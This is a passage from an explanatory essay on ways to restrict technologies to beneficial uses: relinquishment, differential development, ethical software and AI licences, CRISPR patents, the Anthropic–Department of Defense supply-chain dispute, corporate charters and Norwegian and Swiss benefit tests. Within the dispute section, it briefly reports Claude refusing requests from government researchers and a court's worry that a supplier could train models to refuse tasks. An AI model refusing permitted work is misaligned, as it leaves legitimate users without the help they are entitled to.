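If a harmful use can't be designed out, developers can decide not to build the technology. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for this in his essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology, which manipulates matter at the scale of molecules. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large installations, but Joy thought these newer technologies might require little more than knowledge, and their products might copy themselves. A small group could then do damage that once required a state. He called for relinquishment, or giving up the most dangerous technologies and limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

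Joy's comparison also explains why designing against misuse works unusually well for low-enriched fuel. Uranium is hard to enrich, so removing the highly enriched material removes the capability. When the dangerous ingredient is a method that anyone can copy, there is no equivalent material to withhold.

Building nothing satisfies the prohibition on harm but does not promote welfare. Joy cited the United States' decision to give up its biological weapons as a precedent for relinquishing technologies. That decision sacrificed little welfare because the weapons had no peaceful use. Giving up virus engineering would sacrifice far more because vaccine makers depend on it.

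Relinquishment can also fail if a single laboratory capable of building something dangerous refuses to take part, and that laboratory may be the least careful. The inventor Ray Kurzweil objected that giving up whole fields would drive the work into secrecy, and preferred to give up narrow, especially dangerous lines of research. That seems more workable, although someone has to define the restrictions narrowly enough to preserve medical benefits and broadly enough to stop a determined researcher from getting around them.

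### Differential technology development

In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people who can't stop a dangerous technology may still be able to influence the order in which technologies arrive. He recommended that they try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up those that protect against them.

Suppose a dangerous technology will arrive in 2035 and a protection against it in 2040, and that each unprotected year carries a 2 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of disaster over the five years is 1 − 0.98<sup>5</sup>, or 9.6 per cent. If funders bring the protection forward to 2037, the chance falls to 1 − 0.98<sup>2</sup>, or 4 per cent. Bringing both forward by three years leaves the chance at 9.6 per cent, so a general increase in research spending may not help.

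Jonas Sandbrink, Hamish Hobbs and colleagues developed the idea in *Differential Technology Development* (2022), which describes three ways one technology can reduce the risk from another. A safety technology makes the dangerous technology safer, as the daisy chain does for a gene drive. A defensive technology limits the damage, as air filters do when a germ spreads through a building. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as low-enriched fuel does. A malaria vaccine is also a substitute if it makes people less inclined to eliminate a mosquito species.

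This approach aims to lower the total risk from all technologies together, so it doesn't require each one to serve only welfare. A funder would support air filters that prevented more harm than they enabled, even if a firm sold them purely for profit and an army installed them in a bunker where it planned an attack. The approach also accepts that dangerous technologies will probably arrive, whereas a law that took "only for welfare" literally would have to forbid them.

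The main objection is that developers cannot predict which technologies will protect. Even a vaccine could aid an attack if a government vaccinated its own troops before releasing the disease. Research to find animal viruses that might infect people could help vaccine makers, but it could also show an attacker which viruses to use. Funders also face the Collingridge dilemma, because they have to choose early, when they know least about a technology's effects. Work on a protective technology may also speed up a dangerous one if both depend on the same methods.

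Defenders can reply that funders already bet on some technologies over others, so their predictions only need to be somewhat better than they are now. How a technology works is sometimes a good enough guide to whether it could be misused. Clean indoor air protects people from germs that nobody has identified yet, and it is hard to see how anyone could use a ventilation system that removes germs as a weapon. Publishing a list of viruses likely to infect people creates an obvious and immediate risk. Forecasts are least reliable for flexible technologies such as vaccine platforms.

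A developer seeking funding has an incentive to call its product protective, so a funder would do better to ask an independent reviewer how an attacker, a careless farmer or an army might use it, and to ask again once it is in use.

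## Binding users and developers by licence, contract and charter

When designers can't exclude a harmful use of a technology, its supplier can still forbid customers from that use through a term in a licence or contract, called a use restriction. Anyone with a copy of an openly released AI model can remove its safeguards, so the licence may be the only restriction left. The strength of a use restriction depends on how clear its wording is, what legal right supports it, whether anyone notices a breach, and who can sue.

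### "Good, not Evil"

In 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford released software for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. To the MIT License, a short and very permissive open-source licence, he added one sentence, which appears in SPDX's *JSON License*: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Few software licences have come closer to allowing use only for welfare.

Synopsys points out that the licence defines "Software" but neither "Good" nor "Evil". If a slaughterhouse used the software to schedule deliveries of pigs, an animal advocate might call this evil and the owner would call it good, and the licence would give a judge no way to decide. Courts also tend to read an ambiguous term against the person who drafted it. The open-source lawyer Meeker (2019) notes in *Good and not Evil* that the clause caused little practical controversy, because most users could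 convince themselves they were not doing evil.

The clause caused more trouble for companies that take licences seriously, since a company can't vouch for the goodness of all its customers. The software firm Sonatype (2012) joked that a company would need specialists in meta-ethics on its staff, and asked whether it was unenforceable or even invalidated the rest of the licence. Crockford gave IBM and some other large organisations adjusted licences.

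Open-source bodies had a different objection, which would apply even if the clause were clear. Clause 6 of the Open Source Definition forbids licences from stopping anyone using a program in a particular field of endeavour, such as business or genetic research. The Free Software Foundation has a similar principle, the freedom to run a program for any purpose, and TLDRLegal's *The JSON License* reports that the foundation considers Crockford's licence non-free. Such rules are practical because a typical operating system combines thousands of programs by different authors. If one author banned animal laboratories and another banned groups that campaign against them, every user would have to check a long list of moral restrictions.

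Koch (2010), in *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil*, asked the legal mailing list of Debian, a free operating system, whether it could accept Crockford's licence. He also passed on Crockford's final answer, "If you cannot tolerate the license, then do not use the software." Many people chose not to use it. Google's code-hosting service refused to host one of Crockford's programs in 2009, and the Apache Software Foundation barred the licence from its projects in 2016. Crockford wrote in 2012 that the sentence was ineffective but at least stated his intention. In 2022, the maintainers of the Java version removed the sentence and put the software in the public domain.

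### Lists of forbidden uses

Later licences replace "evil" with a list. The best known is the Hippocratic License, published by Ethical Source. An earlier version permitted any use consistent with human rights laws and principles, according to ScanCode LicenseDB's *Hippocratic License v2.1*. That standard is much clearer than "Good", but it protects only people.

Version 3.0 adds ecocide, using a definition close to one that an international panel of lawyers proposed in 2021. It roughly covers unlawful or wanton acts committed by someone who knows they are likely to cause severe and either widespread or long-term damage to the environment. In the text in ScanCode LicenseDB, widespread damage includes damage that "is suffered by an entire ecosystem or species". The licence therefore treats an ecosystem as able to suffer damage, without attributing welfare to it.

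The clause also has a rule for conflicts, under which damage is "wanton" if someone recklessly disregards harm that would be "clearly excessive in relation to the social and economic benefits anticipated". A company that legally drained a marsh to protect a town from floods could argue that the benefits were large enough. An egg producer that crowded its hens would not need this argument, because crowding harms no ecosystem or species as a whole.

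The less well-known *Do No Harm License* excludes deforestation, as well as organisations that lobby against "a safe environment". This is easier for a user to understand than the ecocide clause, but it makes no exception for cases where felling trees might help, such as clearing a plantation to restore a bog.

Ethical Source's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL3)* defends such lists by arguing that conventional open source rests on a false belief that technology is neutral. *The Hippocratic License*, a draft of the licence's website, also argues that the licence complies with the rule on fields of endeavour because it targets activities, not fields. For instance, an oil company may use the software, but not to commit ecocide. The draft admits that a strict traditionalist would disagree. Helmholtz Metadata Collaboration's *Hippocratic License 2.1* notes that the Open Source Initiative has not approved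 version 2.1.

Responsible AI Licenses (RAILs) apply the same approach to AI models. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted about 40,000 software and model repositories that had adopted RAILs by the end of 2023, including the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (2025) found RAILs on 12.1 per cent of models and open-source licences on 61.5 per cent.

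BigScience's OpenRAIL-M, a widely copied licence, forbids uses such as exploiting children, harassing people and giving medical advice. All its restrictions concern people or compliance with the law, so it protects animals and ecosystems only where a law already does. Anyone who passes on a modified model must pass on the restrictions too.

Developers have reworded these clauses as they copied them. McDuff and colleagues want standard wording because variations confuse users and weaken the licences, but they accept that some fields, such as medicine, need their own terms. Users can avoid these clauses by choosing a model without them, and *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* names prominent examples from Mistral, IBM, Alibaba and Microsoft.

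### Who could enforce a software licence

No court is known to have enforced a use restriction from the Hippocratic License or a RAIL licence. Violations are hard to detect because the developer of a downloaded model receives no report of how people use it, and the legal basis for enforcement is also weaker than it appears.

A software licence normally relies on copyright, the author's exclusive right to copy, change and distribute a work. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), an American appeals court held that breaking a condition of an open-source licence can infringe copyright, which allows the author to seek a court order against the user. In *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010), another appeals court held that breaking a condition infringes copyright only if the condition concerns one of the author's exclusive rights. A requirement to credit the author when distributing copies clearly meets this test,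 but a ban on running a lawful copy to plan the felling of a forest probably does not.

The author could still sue for breach of contract, but courts usually award damages for the claimant's own loss, and someone who gave the software away has seldom lost money. Enforcement is even less certain for AI models. A trained model consists of numbers produced by a computer rather than a person, so copyright may not protect it at all.

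The Hippocratic License lets victims enforce its terms, since they have a reason to do so. Under Corporate Accountability Lab's *Hippocratic License 3.0 (HL 3.0)*, the licensee accepts a duty of care to people whom its supply chain directly affects, and those people may sue the licensee if it or a supplier breaks the ethical standards. If a mining company that uses the licensed software poisons a villager's well, for example, the villager might have a claim under the licence. The licence would help less with damage to a remote reef, which may not directly affect anyone.

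The licence gives some people a reason to avoid the software and exposes others to a possible lawsuit, but the people most determined to do harm are the least likely to read it. One supporter, quoted in Ethical Source's announcement of version 3.0, therefore overstated its effect in saying that it gives contributors peace of mind that nobody will use their work to cause harm.

### Patents on gene editing

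A patent is a better basis for a use restriction because its owner can stop others from *using* the invention, as well as from making or selling it. A licensee who goes beyond the permitted uses infringes the patent, and so does anyone who uses the invention without a licence.

The Broad Institute, a research centre in Massachusetts, owns important patents on CRISPR-Cas9, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place. In 2016 it licensed the tool to Monsanto for use in agriculture, with exclusions that the law did not require. Monsanto may not use it to make gene drives, which could disrupt ecosystems, or sterile seeds, which would force farmers to buy new seed every year. The licence also excludes work on commercial tobacco products because of the danger to public health.

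The exclusions in the Broad's licence to Monsanto are clear enough for a laboratory manager to follow, but they rule out methods and products regardless of their effects. Under the licence, Monsanto could not build a gene drive against the screwworm or use sterile seeds to protect wild plants from modified genes. The exclusions are a reasonable way to avoid disasters, but the Broad gave up some possible welfare gains to keep them simple.

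They also don't bind some of the people most likely to build a gene drive. The Broad lets academic and non-profit researchers use CRISPR without a written licence, and much gene drive research takes place in universities. A charity or university could therefore release a drive without breaching an exclusion, though it would still need approval from regulators.

Only the patent owner, or sometimes a company with an exclusive licence, can sue for infringement. If Monsanto broke the terms and the Broad did nothing, a farmer or conservation group could not enforce them. The Broad might hesitate to sue a company that pays it royalties. A new owner might also drop the exclusions, which matters because the University of California has spent years contesting the Broad's American patents.

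Control weakens further after a sale. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court held that selling a product ends the seller's patent rights in that item, even if the buyer agreed to restrictions. The seller can then rely only on the contract with that buyer. Living things are a partial exception. In *Bowman v. Monsanto* (2013), the same court held that a farmer who grows new patented seeds from purchased ones needs the patent holder's permission, because he is making new copies.

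Patents normally last 20 years from the date of the full application. The Broad applied for its first American CRISPR patent in October 2013, so that patent should expire in October 2033, but a gene drive could keep spreading for much longer. Patents also apply only in the country or region that grants them. In 2018 the European Patent Office revoked one of the Broad's main patents over a defect in its claim to an early filing date, which also ended any ethical conditions attached to that patent. In a country with no relevant patent, a laboratory can build what the Broad forbids, although the Broad may still be able to block imports of the resulting products into countries where it has patents.

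When a patent office refuses to patent an invention because it is immoral, it also removes the one owner who could have restricted the invention's use.

Even a valid patent does not let its owner stop the American government from using the invention without permission. Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the owner can only claim reasonable compensation. The statute also covers copyright. A supplier that wants to restrict how the government uses its technology must therefore rely mainly on a contract and on its ability to refuse to supply.

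### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

Anthropic relied on both in a dispute with the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the largely undisputed facts.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. By January 2026, the usage policy for the defence department's work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Even if everyone obeyed the policy, its surveillance clause would protect only Americans' welfare.

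In autumn 2025 the Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also said that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He accepted that the Department makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier.

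Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the Department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree by 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that the company endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it.

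Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth accused the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military" and announced that military contractors could not do any business with it. In March the Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two statutes, and Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts.

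| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Does a supply chain risk require a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic's criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Result | Designation and wider bans unlawful | Department may exclude Claude from its systems and defence contracts |

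The rulings are easier to reconcile than they look. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court did not dispute the finding that Anthropic had no bad motive, but interpreted the statute it was applying as not requiring one. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions". In their view, the designation depended on the company's conduct rather than its motives.

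The courts also disagreed about Anthropic's power over its models. In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the restrictions on the Department were purely contractual. Anthropic cannot see the Department's prompts, and it cannot alter or shut down a model once the Department has it. The appeals court emphasised that Anthropic can train a model to refuse tasks. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as saying the company was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", so a defence system that used Claude might fail when the Department needed it. Both descriptions can be true, because a company that cannot change a model it has already delivered can still train the next one differently.

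The appeals court relied partly on Claude's past refusal of requests from government researchers. According to the California order, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The court's other evidence was a dispute over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas operation. The California order records that an unnamed Anthropic executive had questioned the use, but that Amodei told the Department the company had no objection. These incidents seem weak evidence that Anthropic would disable a weapon in battle, but somewhat better evidence that the Department could not be sure what a future model would refuse to do.

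Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress was worried about threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not about an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

The Department has since told MeriTalk that it no longer uses Anthropic's products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling turns a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two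 days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### Whether a supplier can hold a state to a restriction

The cases concern what a government may do to a supplier that insists on a restriction. So far, the government may stop buying from the supplier and keep it out of defence work. Under the California ruling, the government may not punish the supplier's criticism by cutting it off from the rest of its business. Neither court had to decide whether the Department would be bound by a restriction it had accepted.

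Supporters of the Department say this is right. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical technology creates operational uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful military uses. Another argument, which Hegseth made in harsher language, is democratic: voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. This is a good argument against letting a company decide case by case, but a weaker one against a fixed restriction that both sides know about before they sign. The Department says Anthropic proposed something like case-by-case decisions in December 2025, when it offered to consider exceptions to its restrictions if officials called in real time.

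Lawfare replies that a government which dislikes a supplier's terms can use another supplier and does not need extraordinary powers. Judge Lin likewise accepted that the Department is free to choose its AI vendor. On this view, that freedom already protected the Department's legitimate interest, and the designation mainly made an example of Anthropic.

Both sides therefore agree that a supplier can refuse to sell. A refusal restricts the state's use of one product. If the Department no longer uses Claude, Claude is presumably not being used for mass surveillance there. But OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Department within hours of the break. A refusal prevents a use only if other suppliers also refuse or have nothing as good to offer.

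A supplier is in an even weaker position if a state accepts a restriction and then secretly ignores it. Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, so it would probably have learned of a breach only from an insider or a journalist. It could have prevented breaches by training the model to refuse the forbidden tasks, but the appeals court treated its ability to do so as a reason to exclude the company. A supplier to the American military must now either rely on a promise it can't monitor or build in a safeguard that may lose it the contract.

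### Benefit corporations and purpose trusts

The developers who write these restrictions may need to be bound too. In an ordinary company, directors who put the welfare of hens above profit may worry that shareholders will sue. A public benefit corporation reduces that worry by stating a public benefit in its charter. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, has allowed this form since 2013.

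Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the company's stated public benefit. That benefit can be environmental or scientific, among other things, so a company could presumably commit itself to animal welfare. But the duty to "balance", like the same word in the definition of One Health, sets no weights, minimum or order of priority. A court will generally accept a decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest, and chose something that a person of sound judgement could have approved.

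Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them. In a private company worth $10 billion, that means shares worth $200 million. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough. Customers, neighbours and animals have no claim under this part of the law, and the directors owe them no duty merely because the charter mentions them. Since 2020, holders of a simple majority of the voting shares have been able to convert the company back into an ordinary one.

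A purpose trust puts some of the control outside the company. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for people who can take them to court. A purpose trust serves a goal instead, so the law or the trust document must name someone to enforce it. For a charitable trust, this is usually the state's attorney general. Many American states also allow a trust to care for a particular animal, such as a pet that has outlived its owner, and let a court appoint a person to enforce it. In these states, a person can therefore already go to court on an animal's behalf, though nobody seems to have used this arrangement to control a technology company.

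In 2022 the owners of Patagonia, an American clothing company, gave all its voting shares to a purpose trust and the other shares, about 98 per cent of the total, to an environmental organisation. No investor can now vote to abandon the company's purpose for a higher dividend. This is probably the strongest way for a company to restrict itself, but it is possible only if the owners are willing to give the company away.

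Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has a weaker version. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company, can choose a majority of the board. The company and sufficiently large groups of long-standing shareholders can enforce the trust, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. The stated purpose is to develop advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity, so even a board that fully complied with it would have no duty to consider animals for their own sake.

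### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later created a profit-making subsidiary to raise money. In December 2024 it proposed to turn the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation that the non-profit would no longer control. After talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, it announced in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. The restructuring took effect that October. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the new corporation and the power to appoint and remove its directors.

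The attorneys general attached conditions before agreeing not to object. Under these conditions, the corporation's directors must consider only its mission to benefit humanity, and not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding questions of safety and security. This gives the mission strict priority within a limited area, which is much clearer than telling directors to balance the two. An official outside the company can also enforce the rule. Still, someone has to decide which questions concern safety, and an attorney general's small staff has to find out what happened inside a very large company.

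Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, has also tried to enforce its original purpose. He sued in 2024, claiming that he had donated millions of dollars to a charity which then became a business. OpenAI replied that Musk had himself supported a for-profit structure and was trying to slow a competitor to his own AI company. In March 2025 a federal judge in California declined to block OpenAI's restructuring while the case continued, and in January 2026 she ruled that a jury should hear it.

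Musk's case rested on his donations to OpenAI. Most people who think OpenAI has abandoned its mission gave it nothing, so they can complain to an attorney general but can seldom sue. This protects charities from lawsuits by strangers, but it also means that the private person who sues to enforce a charity's mission may be a wealthy rival with interests of his own.

### Withdrawn pledges

A pledge that appears only on a company's website is easier to withdraw than a charter. In 2018, after employees protested against work on a military drone project, Google published a list of AI applications it would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025, and its new principles refer more generally to human oversight, international law and human rights. Its executives wrote that democracies should lead the development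 of AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to protect people and support national security.

Anthropic made a comparable change a year later. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* had included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The week version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic also refused to loosen two restrictions on the Department of Defense.

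No outsider could have compelled either company to keep its pledge. American consumer protection law may apply to a company that secretly breaks a public promise, since that can deceive customers. A company that announces the change openly faces much less legal risk. That leaves pressure from employees, customers and investors, which worked on Google in 2018 but did not prevent the reversal in 2025.

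Critics often underrate the case for letting developers revise their commitments. Developers write pledges early, when they know little about a technology's effects, as the Collingridge dilemma predicts. Some pledges will turn out to forbid something useful or overlook the real danger. If a vaccine company had promised in 2015 never to alter a virus, keeping that promise might have led to avoidable deaths. If developers could never change their commitments, they would also make fewer of them or word them too vaguely to rule anything out.

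Anthropic argued in its defence that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to study the most capable systems. This reasoning is sound if the others would continue and the developer really is more careful. However, every company in a race can say this about itself, and the competition already existed when Anthropic made the pledge. A pledge to pause does little to restrict a developer if it applies only when the developer would lose little by pausing.

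Even if commitments must change, one can object that Google and Anthropic each decided alone, when keeping the pledge had become expensive. A developer could instead be free to tighten a commitment at once, but loosen it only with an independent trustee's consent, after a notice period and with published reasons. For example, a company selling automated egg barns might promise a maximum number of hens per square metre and give a trustee for the hens a veto over any increase. Few companies would agree to this while competitors could sell more crowded barns without such consent.

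## Requiring proof of benefit before approval

A government can forbid anyone to sell a technology until its developer has shown that it does some good, rather than rely on a supplier's licence or pledge. This condition, a benefit test, goes beyond the proof of safety that most approval laws require. The useless pebble-polishing machine could pass a safety test but would probably fail a benefit test. Benefit tests are therefore the restriction in existing law that comes closest to "only for welfare".

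### Norway's Gene Technology Act

Norway enacted the best-known benefit test in 1993. Section 10 of the *Gene Technology Act* (Ministry of Climate and Environment, 1993) allows the government to approve the release of a genetically modified organism only "when there is no risk of adverse effects on health or the environment". In addition to this no-harm rule, the section contains the benefit test, which requires officials to give considerable weight to whether the release will benefit society and is likely to promote sustainable development. Section 1 adds that production and use must be ethically justifiable, so officials assess sustainability, social benefit and ethics as well as safety.

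The Act is most explicit about animals in its rules on cloning. It bans cloning vertebrates and crustaceans. The ministry may make exceptions for basic research and medicine, but never for primates. An applicant must weigh the project's benefits against the animals' stress or suffering, taking account of their integrity, instincts and welfare, and must review alternatives to cloning.

A government-appointed advisory board, Bioteknologirådet, assesses the three criteria, and the environmental authorities then decide. According to *Non-safety Assessments of Genome-Edited Organisms* (Myskja and Myhr, 2020), the board counts social benefit only within Norway but considers sustainability and ethics worldwide. Its questions about a modified crop cover people, animals and ecosystems, including whether genes will spread to wild relatives, how the crop affects the health and welfare of animals that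 eat it, and whether the farmers who grow it will still make a living in twenty years.

The Act does not specify how much benefit a product must have. Many Norwegians have read it as requiring a new product to be better than existing ones. The ministry rejects that reading, but giving benefit "considerable weight" could mean almost anything from using it to settle close cases to refusing any product that lacks it.

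### The record to 2020

Norway belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends much EU law to a few countries outside the Union. A company with EU approval to release a modified organism may therefore sell it in Norway unless the Norwegian government prohibits it. By 2020 nobody had submitted an application specifically to Norway, so officials had used the Act only to decide whether to block organisms the EU had approved.

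Myskja and Myhr report that Norway had until then approved no modified food under the Act. It had approved five carnations with new colours and prohibited ten plants.

| Main reason | Plants prohibited | Year |
|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic resistance genes might spread to disease-causing bacteria | One chicory, one maize, three oilseed rapes | Four in 1997, one in 2012 |
| The plant or its added genes might spread in the environment | Four oilseed rapes | One in 2012, three in 2017 |
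| Ethics | One maize | 2017 |

Officials also noted that all ten plants lacked social benefit. But nine had already failed on safety, so the benefit test probably did not affect the decisions on those nine.

The exception was a maize called 1507, which tolerates the herbicide glufosinate-ammonium. Norway does not let its farmers use this herbicide because it considers the chemical toxic to people and other mammals. The board argued that importing the maize would mean accepting risks for farm workers abroad that Norway would not accept at home.

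One objection to banning the maize is that Norway imports many ordinary crops treated abroad with pesticides it bans. Myskja and Myhr reply that breeders developed the maize specifically for use with glufosinate-ammonium, which is not true of the ordinary crops. This difference justifies the ban only if the breeder's aim matters morally. A toxic spray harms a farm worker who breathes it in, whatever the breeder intended. If the concern is welfare, Norway should apply the same rule to all imports treated with the spray.

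### The carnations

The board writes questions about each product's sustainability and benefits, and the authorities have sent them to some applicants. Only one applicant, the producer of some of the carnations, ever answered.

Myskja and Myhr suggest that the others did not reply because Norway is too small a market to justify the effort. By answering, a company would also implicitly accept that regulators may ask such questions, which could encourage larger countries to do the same. Safety studies help protect a company from lawsuits, but it is unlikely to be sued for selling an unsustainable maize. The board cannot afford its own field studies, so it has mostly had to judge benefits from applications written to demonstrate safety.

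The carnation producer described its measures to make production more sustainable. It also claimed that the flowers offered buyers new colours, added to biological knowledge, and gave local workers jobs and better wages. The board was not persuaded, because the producer had no data comparing its flowers with ordinary carnations and because any successful flower business creates jobs. It considered a few more colours a negligible benefit in a market that already had many.

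Until then, the board had demanded a positive contribution to sustainability or society, which the carnations did not make. A majority recommended approval anyway, because the flowers mattered so little that a ban seemed excessive. Critics called this inconsistent, and some members later agreed that they should have voted against the carnations. Myskja and Myhr suggest, more charitably, that the board was implicitly adopting a lenient standard for low-impact products that nobody eats.

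The majority was probably right about the carnations, but its decision is awkward for anyone who wants technology to serve only welfare. Faced with a harmless and fairly useless product, most board members did not think uselessness was a good enough reason to forbid it.

### Norway since 2020

Norway has since narrowed the test. *Lovvedtak 63 (2024–2025)* (2025), an amendment passed by Stortinget, the Norwegian parliament, in May 2025, allows officials to approve field trials without assessing ethics, social benefit or sustainability. For clinical trials of human medicines, they must not make that assessment under the Act. According to the government's bill, *Endringer i genteknologiloven*, the assessment for trials of animal medicines stays the same. Committee members from seven parties supported the changes, which took effect on 1 October 2025.

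In March 2026 the Norwegian Environment Agency approved a field trial of a potato modified to resist late blight. It was the first trial of a modified plant approved in the Act's 33 years, according to Bioteknologirådet's *Norsk og europeisk regulering av GMO* (2026). The agency had approved a modified vaccine for Arctic foxes the year before. The number of approved carnations has risen to six, and they are still the only modified organisms that may be marketed under the Act.

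The board no longer supports the test. In June 2026, 10 of its 15 members recommended abolishing the three extra criteria. They think that EU safety assessments are thorough enough, and that the Norwegian criteria add little and create unpredictability. Norway could still ban the cultivation of particular crops, because a 2015 EU directive lets countries do so on broad grounds, including social and economic ones. The other five members, including Myhr, think the criteria allow democratic control and build consumer trust. They also point to Norway's vulnerable ecosystems and small-scale farming.

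All 15 agreed that the criteria need an overhaul if they are kept. The board has found them very hard to apply consistently, often because applications lack the relevant information. It also admits that the official questions, which its predecessors largely wrote, are mainly about possible harm and give applicants little opportunity to show benefit.

Genteknologiutvalget, a government-appointed committee, had already proposed a revision in *NOU 2023* (2023). Its members unanimously wanted to replace the three criteria with a single question, whether a release is ethically justifiable, and to answer it using four principles: benefit, sustainability, fair distribution and openness. A majority hoped the new test would speed up sustainable products as well as slow down others.

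That hope seems unrealistic. The maize is the only product that Norway has banned on the extra criteria alone, and Bioteknologirådet knows of no application approved because of them. Norway can be stricter than the EU but cannot approve what EU law forbids. The ministry told the board that a large benefit could outweigh a small environmental risk if a developer applied only in Norway. Such applications would mostly be for field trials, and the 2025 amendment lets officials skip the assessment for those. Parliament therefore made the assessment optional in most of the cases where it could have helped an applicant.

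The amendment does count benefit in a product's favor elsewhere. If a product meets an especially large need that nothing else can meet, officials may grant conditional approval with somewhat less evidence about harm, and the developer must supply the rest later. This seems a better use of a benefit test, because it lets the regulator accept more uncertainty when the benefit is larger.

### Article 8 of the Swiss Act

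Under Article 8 of the Swiss Gene Technology Act, a genetic modification must have a benefit only if it substantially harms the characteristics, functions or way of life typical of an animal or plant species. Such a modification violates the creature's dignity unless more important interests justify it. Officials judge each case separately and consider the difference between animals and plants.

The Article lists the interests that can count: human and animal health, a secure food supply, less damage to the environment, better ecological conditions, a substantial economic, social or ecological benefit to society, and knowledge. Economic benefit and knowledge go beyond welfare, unless one treats them only as means to it. The list has no weights, so officials have to choose their own rule for when these interests conflict.

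Article 8 would cover the hen edited to feel no distress in her cage, since she has lost much of her species' typical way of life. The developer would have to show that a benefit such as cheaper eggs justified the loss. Even then, a farmer could not keep her, because Article 9 permits the production and sale of genetically modified vertebrates only for research, therapy and diagnostics. Article 9 is easier to enforce, since an inspector can check an animal's purpose without weighing benefits against losses.

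Switzerland has hardly tested these rules on commercial genetically modified crops, because it does not allow farmers to grow them. Voters approved a five-year moratorium in 2005, and parliament has repeatedly extended it, most recently to the end of 2030. Researchers may still run field trials. The moratorium is clear and cheap to enforce, but it applies to these crops whether they would save insects or kill them.

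The government published a draft law on new breeding techniques in April 2025. It would allow gene-edited plants without foreign genes if they offer "added value" for agriculture, the environment or consumers compared with conventional plants. Many people wrongly think the Norwegian Act sets this comparative standard. The list does not include animals, and the standard is easy to meet because a plant needs to add value in only one of the three areas. A wheat that earns farmers more money arguably qualifies, even if it does nothing for wildlife, and a plant that farmers or consumers will pay extra for could nearly always pass.

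### Excluded traits in the European Union

In June 2026 the EU adopted a regulation on plants that breeders produce with certain new genomic techniques, such as gene editing, without adding genes from species that cannot crossbreed with the plant. The European Commission lists it as Regulation 2026/1388. The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028.

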